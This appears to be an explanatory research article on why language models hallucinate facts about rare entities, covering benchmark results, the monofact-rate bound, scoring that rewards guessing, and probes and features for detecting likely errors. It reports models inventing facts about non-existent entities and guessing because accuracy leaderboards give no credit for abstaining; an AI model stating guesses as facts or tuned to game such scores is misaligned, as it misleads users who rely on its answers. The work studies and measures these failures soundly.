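Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference text supports. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's list covers. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of the 20 models, at 83%, but its recall was only 9%.

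In a separate experiment, the researchers divided entities into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each.

| Model (precision / recall, %) | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69 / 34 | 64 / 34 | 62 / 47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 35 | 43 / 37 | 48 / 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46 / 9 | 43 / 9 | 43 / 9 |

DeepSeek V3.2 does better on popular entities by both measures, as usual. GPT-5.4 covers more of the facts about popular entities, but the text supports a smaller share of its statements about them. The researchers judged 500 statements per group, so GPT-5.4's seven-point drop in precision is a little over two standard errors. DeepSeek's rise is more than three standard errors, and Llama 4 Scout's small changes could easily be due to chance.

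The precision figures by popularity don't show whether GPT-5.4 tells more falsehoods about famous people, because they don't separate contradicted statements from undecided ones. An unsupported statement may be true but missing from the passages that the judge saw. In the main experiment, which used a different judge, the text supported 67% of GPT-5.4's statements, contradicted 5%, and left 28% undecided.

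The prompt also encourages longer lists for popular entities, with the guidance that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. Longer lists probably include more obscure details, which are harder to verify. When Giordano and Razniewski varied the requested length, GPT-5.4's precision fell from about 66% for the shortest lists to between 52% and 55% for longer ones.

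Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its precision from 71% to 54% without increasing the share of contradicted statements, which was 5.5% at low effort and 5.0% at high effort. The model mainly added statements that the judge couldn't settle. Recall rose from 17% to 31%, and the number of empty lists fell from 90 to 15 out of 500.

Contradictions are a better guide to falsehoods, and their rate doesn't track recall. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 Nano both had recall below 10%, but the reference text contradicted 18% of Llama 4 Scout's statements and 2.5% of GPT-5 Nano's.

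The researchers also tested 100 entities that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43, and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek invented the most facts, about 45 for each entity it failed to reject, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.4 and 7 for Llama. None of the models could have learned anything about these entities, so differences in exposure can't explain why the models behaved so differently.

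Refusal can also depend on the kind of entity. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people but for at most 16 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model hold back information about people. If they are right, a low score on rare people partly measures caution about privacy.

### Several right answers and some wrong answer keys

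The Cinémathèque de Tanger, a cinema in Morocco, has three founders. Li's grading accepts any one of them, so a model that can name only one scores the same as a model that can name all three. This is reasonable for trivia, but a pharmacist who asks which drugs interact with a rare medicine needs the complete list. A correct but partial answer could be dangerous, and tests that accept a single name can't detect what it leaves out.

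Sources can also disagree. Sturb and LawrenceC point to a question about when the University of Oxford was founded. There is evidence of teaching there in 1096, but the royal charter dates from 1248. They also found a question about a Mongolian political party whose founding year is 1920 in some sources and 1921 in others. A model that gives one date may have learned only one account, or learned both and picked one. To find out which, researchers need to ask for all the known accounts and score how many the model gives.

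Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem for rare entities, because fewer people have checked the facts. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia gave 2017. Questions with mistakes like this moved from tier 7 to tier 5 when Li corrected and retested them, because the original test had marked some models' correct answers wrong.

Shared names cause a similar problem. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 25% of the questions about computer scientists because at least two researchers with 50 or more citations had the same name. Li used a stricter definition and flagged 59 of the 345. If a model describes the other researcher, the answer counts as a hallucination even though every statement in it may be true of that person.

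Mistakes in the answer key make error rates on rare entities look higher than they are, and they could also make a monitor look worse. If a monitor gives a low risk score to a correct answer that the key marks as wrong, the test counts this as a miss. Test builders in niche fields should check a sample of the rarest answers by hand before attributing errors to the model or the monitor.

### When a cautious model does answer

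A user who receives an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The error rate here is therefore the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given, excluding refusals. The figures below are approximate because some answers received half marks.

| Share of given answers that are wrong | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4% | 32% | 78% |
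| Claude Fable 5 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 7% | 30% | 60% |

GPT-5 mini answers 6% of tier 7 questions incorrectly and 4% correctly, so about 60% of its answers are wrong. Refusing prevents many wrong answers, but the answers it still gives are unreliable. The tiers exaggerate how steeply the risk rises, because Li sorted the questions partly by which models got them wrong. Still, all three models show the same increase, despite their very different guessing rates.

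A model's exposure to an entity during training is a good predictor of whether it knows a fact about that entity. Exposure predicts how often the model states a falsehood only if the model usually guesses when it doesn't know, as Gemma 3 27B does, so the common claim that models hallucinate more about rare entities is too broad. A cautious model may state few falsehoods about rare entities because it seldom answers questions about them, but users still have more reason to doubt the answers it does give than its answers about common entities.

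## Why models guess about rare facts

After pretraining alone, a model asked for a birthday it has never seen usually gives a date instead of saying it doesn't know. This is because pretraining rewards it for predicting how text continues, and a date nearly always follows the words "was born on". Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that writers seldom stop mid-sentence to say they don't know, so a model gives that continuation very little probability.

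Predicting text well and telling the truth are different goals. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a model generates whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false. They showed that how often a good predictor must produce such falsehoods depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text.

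### Estimating what the corpus left out

The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences, each giving one person's birthday. The method estimates how likely the next such sentence from the same sources is to be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

We can estimate this by removing each of the 1,000 sentences in turn and checking whether its birthday appears in the other 999. A birthday that appears only once in the corpus would be new to someone who had read only the other sentences. If 200 birthdays appear once, that is true of 200 of the 1,000 sentences, or 20%, so the chance that the next sentence contains an unseen birthday is also about 20%. Kalai and Vempala call this share of sentences the monofact rate, and later work also calls it the singleton rate.

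The monofact rate is a share of mentions, not of people, so it can be low even if a large fraction of the entities in a corpus are rare. If the other 800 sentences cover 40 celebrities with 20 mentions each, then 83% of the people appear once, but the rate is still 20%. Similarly, 23% of the linked entities in Wikipedia have a single hyperlink, but those links make up at most 2.3% of the total.

### From missing facts to false statements

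Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it gives the same probability occur in text, on average, with that probability. Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration, because a model that gives a group of statements too much probability could predict better by scaling that probability down. Calibration means something different for a monitor, where it compares confidence with correctness.

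If a fifth of new birthday sentences contain birthdays that weren't in the training data, a calibrated model has to put about a fifth of its probability on such birthdays. The training data doesn't show which of them are true, and each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so almost all of that fifth goes to false statements.

In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

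hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third term is tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The last term accounts for chance in which documents the corpus includes, and shrinks as the number of documents, n, grows.

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that all the facts are true, and that the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Real training text contains errors, which would probably cause more hallucinations. The proof further assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is the most likely to make the bound too pessimistic, because real text often contains clues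 about facts it doesn't state.

This version guarantees nothing about birthdays, because 300 ÷ 364 is 82%, far more than the monofact rate in the example. It works for facts with an enormous number of false variants, such as who ate what and where. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that works for birthdays, because its third term is only 2 ÷ 364, about half a percentage point. The theorem also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know".

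In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus. They conclude that a base model, which has had only pretraining, should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That minimum is rounded and assumes a very large corpus. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% if the corpus has 100 million birthday statements, but only about 8% if it has one million. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that errs on about 20% of birthday facts, so calibration alone doesn't require a higher rate.

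Bad calibration alone doesn't keep a model from hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumptions that true statements are scarce and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false ones. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements, but a model could avoid it by only repeating its training text or by declining to answer anything else.

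### Telling valid statements from errors

The bound on birthdays follows from a more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues consider the task of labelling statements as valid or not, where half are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier.

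Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true dates, which are half the examples, so its error rate is 50%. The bound is twice that rate minus the correction of 2/364, or 99.5%. This is very close to the rate at which the model would give a wrong date, which is 364 times out of 365, or 99.7%.

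The same result explains why models rarely misspell words, since spelling, unlike birthdays, has patterns that a classifier can learn. Counting the letters in a word also follows a simple rule, but a model that reads text as tokens is badly suited to applying it. Letter counting therefore needs a better model, whereas more examples of birthdays would help with the people they cover.

### Exams that reward guessing

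When developers train a base model to be an assistant, they could teach it to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. They found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it some credit, but possibly less than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Suppose a model is 10% confident in an answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, so the expected score of a guess is 0.1 − 0.9 × the penalty for a wrong answer.

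| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Confidence needed to justify a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | any above 0% |
| 1/9 | 0 | above 10% |
| 1 | −0.8 | above 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | above 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | above 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses on 1,000 such questions can expect to gain 100 points and state 900 falsehoods. A penalty of just over a ninth of a point for each one would make "I don't know" the better answer.

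On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that declining to answer would earn no credit, it answered nearly everything. The share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given without the instruction. The model had evidently been declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong, perhaps just by recognising which subjects were unfamiliar.

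The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
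| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, a trade most users would probably accept. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out. When the scoring subtracted 1 point for each error, all four models scored higher with the check.

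Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that models can adjust how readily they guess. Current models might not adjust enough. When the instructions set stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have given them a better score.

These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in released models comes from those scores. Developers can resist this incentive, since Li found that the small GPT-5 models guess far less often than the GPT-4.1 models.

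### Varying how often facts repeat

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They took film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few facts had many copies and most had few. By changing the shape of this distribution, they could set the monofact rate anywhere from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of training examples at 10,000.

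The models were bigrams, which predict each word or name from only the one before it. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be this far below the monofact rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the monofact rate.

Bigram models are a crude test because they can hallucinate even when they have seen every fact many times. For example, a bigram model predicts a film's genre from the director's name alone. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster. But the training sets were all the same size, so those with fewer one-off biographies also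 contained fewer different people. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having less to memorise.

Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. In one run with T5-small, they trained normally for two thirds of the time, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

The same treatment increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models. Repeating examples at the start of training instead reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. This smaller figure is probably the better guide to most current chatbots, because their design is closer to GPT-2 than to T5. The bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, but the increase in GPT-2 shows that miscalibration doesn't guarantee this.

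Deliberate miscalibration had other drawbacks. T5-small's accuracy on prompts for specific facts stopped improving, whereas the untreated model's kept rising slowly. The setting the researchers found most robust reduced hallucination by up to 38%, but raised miscalibration by up to 17% and needed 1.5 times as much computing. They also warn that a model may keep producing the repeated facts.

The treatment might not help when a user asks about a rare entity. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely, and they suggest that the treatment works by steering models towards facts they have learned well. A user who asks for an obscure person's birthday has already chosen the subject, so the model can't switch to a better-known one.

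### Capitals, citations and new materials

The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It isn't calibrated as a predictor of text, but users don't need it to be.

The monofact rate also doesn't predict the error rate. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their monofact rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles should also have a low rate, because a published work usually appears in several catalogues, reference lists and CVs. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The same could apply to court cases that later judgments cite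 often.

The theorem assumes only that a model misses facts that never appeared in its training text, but real models, such as BLOOM, also miss many facts that appeared several times. The bound is also an average over questions asked as often as they occur in the training text, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate than the 20% in the birthday example.

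The argument is weaker for facts that follow a pattern. A model could infer from a new drug's name ending in "-mab" that it is an antibody, but not when regulators approved it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied inferences from patterns in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then counted exact matches with results newer than the models' training data. Models trained on data with a higher monofact rate made more correct discoveries. So when the training data contains useful patterns, some guesses about unseen facts are right, and a monitor that flags everything unfamiliar would flag those correct guesses too.

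### Can a monitor spot the guesses?

Kalai and Vempala note that several studies have detected hallucinations from a model's weights, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. They consider this consistent with their theory, because a model trained to predict text will produce guesses whether or not something inside it marks them as guesses.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an extreme case, a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training data and spreads its guesses evenly over all dates for everyone else. If it always answers, it gives a memorised date a probability of 100% and a guessed date a probability of 0.3%. A monitor that used these probabilities would have an AUROC of almost 1.0 over all questions.

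Among people who don't appear in the training data, the same monitor would score 0.5, and a probe on the hidden states couldn't do better. Nothing in the trained model depends on these people's true birthdays, so the proof can treat each date as a random draw made after training. No signal inside the model can identify the one guess in 365 that will be right.

Models see many rare facts only a few times and learn them imperfectly. A monitor might be able to use the traces these facts leave, but the theory can't predict how well, because it assumes an ideal model that either remembers a fact perfectly or has never seen it.

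## Building a monitor from a model's internal state

Whether a monitor can use the traces of a half-learned fact depends partly on how someone builds it. The standard design is a probe, which is cheap to make. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained and tested probes on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The procedure has six steps:

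1. Collect questions with reliable answers from the field in which people will use the monitor.
2. Have the model answer them, and label each answer right or wrong.
3. Choose the token and the layer at which to read the hidden state.
4. Run the model over the text again and save that hidden state for every question.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the saved states.
6. Choose the risk score above which to withhold an answer or check it.

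Several of these choices can make a monitor look much better in a test than it will be in use.

### Labelling the answers

The labels should come from answers the model wrote itself. Aiersilan instead took ready-made true and false answers from four question sets and read the hidden state at the last token of each. The best layer's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for every model and question set. So the hidden states separate true answers from false ones when the model wrote neither. A model's own errors are probably harder to catch, because they are the false answers it gave the highest probability.

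This design also put rival methods that compare several sampled answers at a disadvantage, because they had no access to the ready-made answer they were supposed to judge. They scored no higher than 0.54, which Aiersilan attributes to the test rather than the methods.

Refusals need a separate label from correct and incorrect answers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared monitors on four models, of which only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. The language model that graded the answers marked about 88% of Gemma's refusals as correct. Gemma mostly refused questions about unfamiliar people, so it seemed to answer best about them, and the probe's AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 on the other three models. Leaving out the refusals didn't fix the Gemma test, because the model was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 entities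 it did answer questions about.

Leaving out borderline answers makes a monitor's task easier than it is in real use, where the monitor has to score those answers too. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three automatic measures of answer quality and assigned a label only when all three agreed.

### The name, the question or the answer

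In the models discussed here, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the text before it. In "When was Dante born?", the state at "Dante" can reflect "When was" but not "born". The choice of token therefore limits what a probe can detect.

| Where to read | What the state can reflect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name | How much the model knows about the entity | May not reflect which fact the user wants |
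| Last token of the prompt | The entity and the whole question | Can't reflect which answer the model goes on to sample |
| Tokens of the answer | The question and the answer so far | The model has to write the answer first |

A probe that reads the model's internal state at the name can easily pick up the spelling instead of the model's knowledge. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka found that famous and invented athletes were slightly better separated at the name, but relied on the end of the prompt because a rare string of letters can cause unusual activity by itself. The number of tokens in a name alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. In the later study, a classifier that used only the letters to distinguish real names from invented ones reached 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes.

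If a probe reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, an operator can send a risky question to a search engine before the model answers. Ji and colleagues tested such a probe on Llama 2 7B across 15 kinds of task, and it predicted hallucination with an average accuracy of about 84%. It took 0.05 seconds per question, while writing an answer took over 3 seconds. But because the probe runs before the model answers, it gives the same risk score whether the model then samples a correct date or a wrong one.

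A probe on the answer can distinguish those two attempts. Brzezinka reports that Orgad and colleagues (2025) found the most information about truthfulness at the tokens that state the exact answer. For a birthday, that means probing the date rather than the full stop. Long answers contain many such tokens, so a monitor must keep a running score.

### Fitting the probe

A logistic probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

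risk = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights were 0.4, −0.6 and 1, and the constant was −1.2. The total would be 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) gives a risk of 67%.

Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise this quantity:

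−Σ [y log(risk) + (1 − y) log(1 − risk)] + λ‖w‖²

The label y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the sum is large when the probe assigns low risk to wrong answers or high risk to right ones. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty matters because a probe usually has far more weights than training examples. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and Aiersilan trained on about 280 examples per question set. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so it should be judged only by its score on held-out examples. A more flexible classifier adds little. When Aiersilan replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, AUROC rose by at most about 0.01.

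Studies disagree about the best layer. Aiersilan's probes on ordinary text worked best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen, while Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers. Most builders therefore try every layer, but reporting only the best one can overstate how well a probe works. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 athletes, so there was nothing to detect, and picked the best layer each time. The average AUROC was still about 0.65, and one shuffle in twenty scored above a cutoff of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. Choosing the layer on one set of entities and reporting the score on another avoids this problem.

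All the questions about an entity should also go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can memorise which names go with errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked two models to recall the catalogue identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that used only the identifiers, and no hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets, so part of this score may come from memorising the fake ones.

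### Choosing a threshold

A cut-off of 0.5 is a common default, but it has no special meaning if a missed error is worse than an unnecessary check. A better way is to sort a fresh set of labelled answers by risk and find the highest cut-off at which the answers below it stay within the acceptable error rate.

A probe's risk scores can be badly off if it learned a task other than predicting wrong answers. Brzezinka's later probes learned to tell real entities from invented ones. When read as the chance of a wrong answer, their scores were off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average. Refitting the scores to right and wrong answers reduced this gap to about 6 points or less. However, Brzezinka points out that a flat monitor, which gives every question the same risk, would have removed the gap altogether.

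A probe may also fail on a new kind of task. Ji and colleagues' probe for question answering was right 73% of the time on unfamiliar question sets and 65% on translation. A probe trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering. A hospital that wants a monitor for questions about rare drugs should therefore collect and label such questions rather than rely on a probe trained on film trivia.

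### KEEN scores an entity from its name

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) built KEEN, a probe that estimates how much a model knows about an entity by predicting the share of questions about it that the model answers correctly. For example, Pythia 12B correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington, so a perfectly accurate probe would output 0.67 for Washington.

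The researchers took 3,472 entities from PopQA and used facts from Wikidata to write an average of 5.3 questions about each. They gave each model the text "This document describes", followed by the entity's name, and saved the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each number in the hidden states to between 0 and 1 and averaged the three layers. Like a logistic probe, KEEN multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and applies the σ function, but its training minimises the squared difference between its score and the model's accuracy on the questions about that entity. No entity appeared in both the training and test sets.

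Across six models, KEEN's scores had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with accuracy, so they account for roughly a third to just under half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. This comparison overstates KEEN's advantage because the researchers used raw view counts, and a few very large values can weaken this kind of correlation. When they used the logarithm of page views instead, the correlation came close to KEEN's in one case, the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B (0.65 against 0.66), but KEEN's was still higher in the others.

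KEEN scores also change when a model gains new knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one entity at a time. Accuracy on these entities rose by 16 percentage points on average, and their KEEN scores rose by 0.18.

In the same experiment, fine-tuning made the model worse at questions about other entities, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. Across 85 entities selected for this pattern, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the average KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers took the hidden states from a middle layer and skipped most of the later layers, accuracy returned to about its original level. The model still encoded the facts, but its later layers no longer turned them into correct answers. A probe applied to the entity's name can therefore miss errors that arise in later layers.

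KEEN also tends to score entities too high when the model has little knowledge of them and too low when it has a lot. If rare entities are mostly in the first group, a fixed cut-off on the score will let too many of them through.

KEEN's biggest limitation for users is that it gives only one score per entity. Gottesman and Geva explain that it might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon without revealing that the model can't name the military academy he attended. Every question about Napoleon gets the same score, so KEEN's AUROC among those questions is 0.5. It can help decide which entities need a search, but it can't identify which of several answers about one drug is wrong.

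### Features for known and unknown entities

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions in the hidden states without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a tone.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses could put some entities in the wrong group.

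Each feature's score was how often it was active at the last token of a known name minus how often it was active at the last token of an unknown one. The feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest was selected as the known-entity feature. The unknown-entity feature was selected the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature responds to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

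To test whether these features influence behaviour, the researchers added a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model read the question:

new state = old state + α × feature direction

One experiment used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which Gemma 2 2B already refused to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Changing the model's weights so that they could not write to the unknown-entity direction cut refusals sharply. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model hallucinate facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise refused to answer a question about.

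Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Some of the model's later attention heads, which copy information between tokens, normally collect an entity's attributes from its name. Adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities.

The added direction was very large, about twice as long as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. However, Brzezinka's test on Gemma-4-12B supports the same conclusion. Pushing the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing them towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented ones from 73% to 0%. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often made the output nonsensical.

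Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that could detect wrong answers, because a feature for unknown names isn't a detector of wrong answers. They looked for features that differed between Gemma 2B's right and wrong answers. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but modest. That score covers films, cities and songs without separating them by rarity. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

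### When a name is half familiar

The default-refusal circuit that Anthropic traced in Claude also contains features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the default refusal. The known-entity features suppress these unfamiliar-name features as well.

This circuit can fail when a name is only half familiar. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude refused to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

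The errors that get past this circuit may be most common for moderately familiar names. A monitor that measures only familiarity would have the same weakness, because it would assign a fairly low risk to any question about Karpathy, whether about his job or the title of his third paper.

A few traced prompts can't show how often this happens. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

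### Signals that need less access

Researchers often sort monitors by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text of the answers, grey-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use the model's internal state.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | Chat interface |
| Semantic entropy | Whether repeated answers agree in meaning | Chat interface, several answers per question |
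| Sequence probability | How likely the model was to write these exact words | Token probabilities |
| Probe or feature | Internal patterns that accompany errors or unfamiliar names | Hidden states |

A provider that hides the weights rules out probes and features, but may still return token probabilities.

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. It mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. If a model assigns 45% to "Florence" and 45% to "He was born in Florence", each answer looks uncertain, although the model assigns a total of 90% to the same fact.

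Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping several answers by meaning. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers score 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday score 1.10, the maximum for three answers. A model that gives the same wrong date every time scores 0, so semantic entropy misses consistent errors.

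In Brzezinka's later study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 for wrong answers on the three models that never refused. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, but the 0.91 came from a model that was mostly right about only 7 of 240 entities. No difference between the best method and the runner-up was statistically clear. The main practical difference is that semantic entropy needed five full answers and a second model to group them, and could be used only after the model had answered.

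Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it performed badly in these studies. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether it could answer a question accurately, it tended to say yes whether or not it could. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B if it was sure it knew an entity after it had got all of that entity's attributes wrong, and it also leaned towards yes. Both are small, old models, so newer ones may do better.

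### How much the hidden states add

A probe's high AUROC doesn't show that the hidden states are necessary, because signals that are easier to obtain may contain the same information. Li and colleagues tested this by combining the question, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, agreement between samples and other signals into one predictor. They then measured how much its AUROC rose when they added a probe.

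For the catalogue identifiers, the gain was 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, because the combined predictor was already close to perfect. For multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, it was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the predictor also included the full text of the model's response. These gains are real but small, and come from two small models in one technical field.

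A probe may partly be detecting how difficult the question is. Ji and colleagues tried to predict Llama 2's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B. On question answering, this probe was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a probe on Llama 2's own states, so most of the signal was not specific to what Llama 2 knew. This suggests that when a model's weights are hidden, one could predict its errors by running an open model on the same questions and training a probe on that model's states. This would probably fail for facts that only one of the two models had seen.

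*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for hidden states read early in a model's reasoning. These states add little to predictions across different questions once the predictor includes question difficulty, but they do help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Distinguishing between such answers is closer to what a user needs when all their questions are equally obscure.

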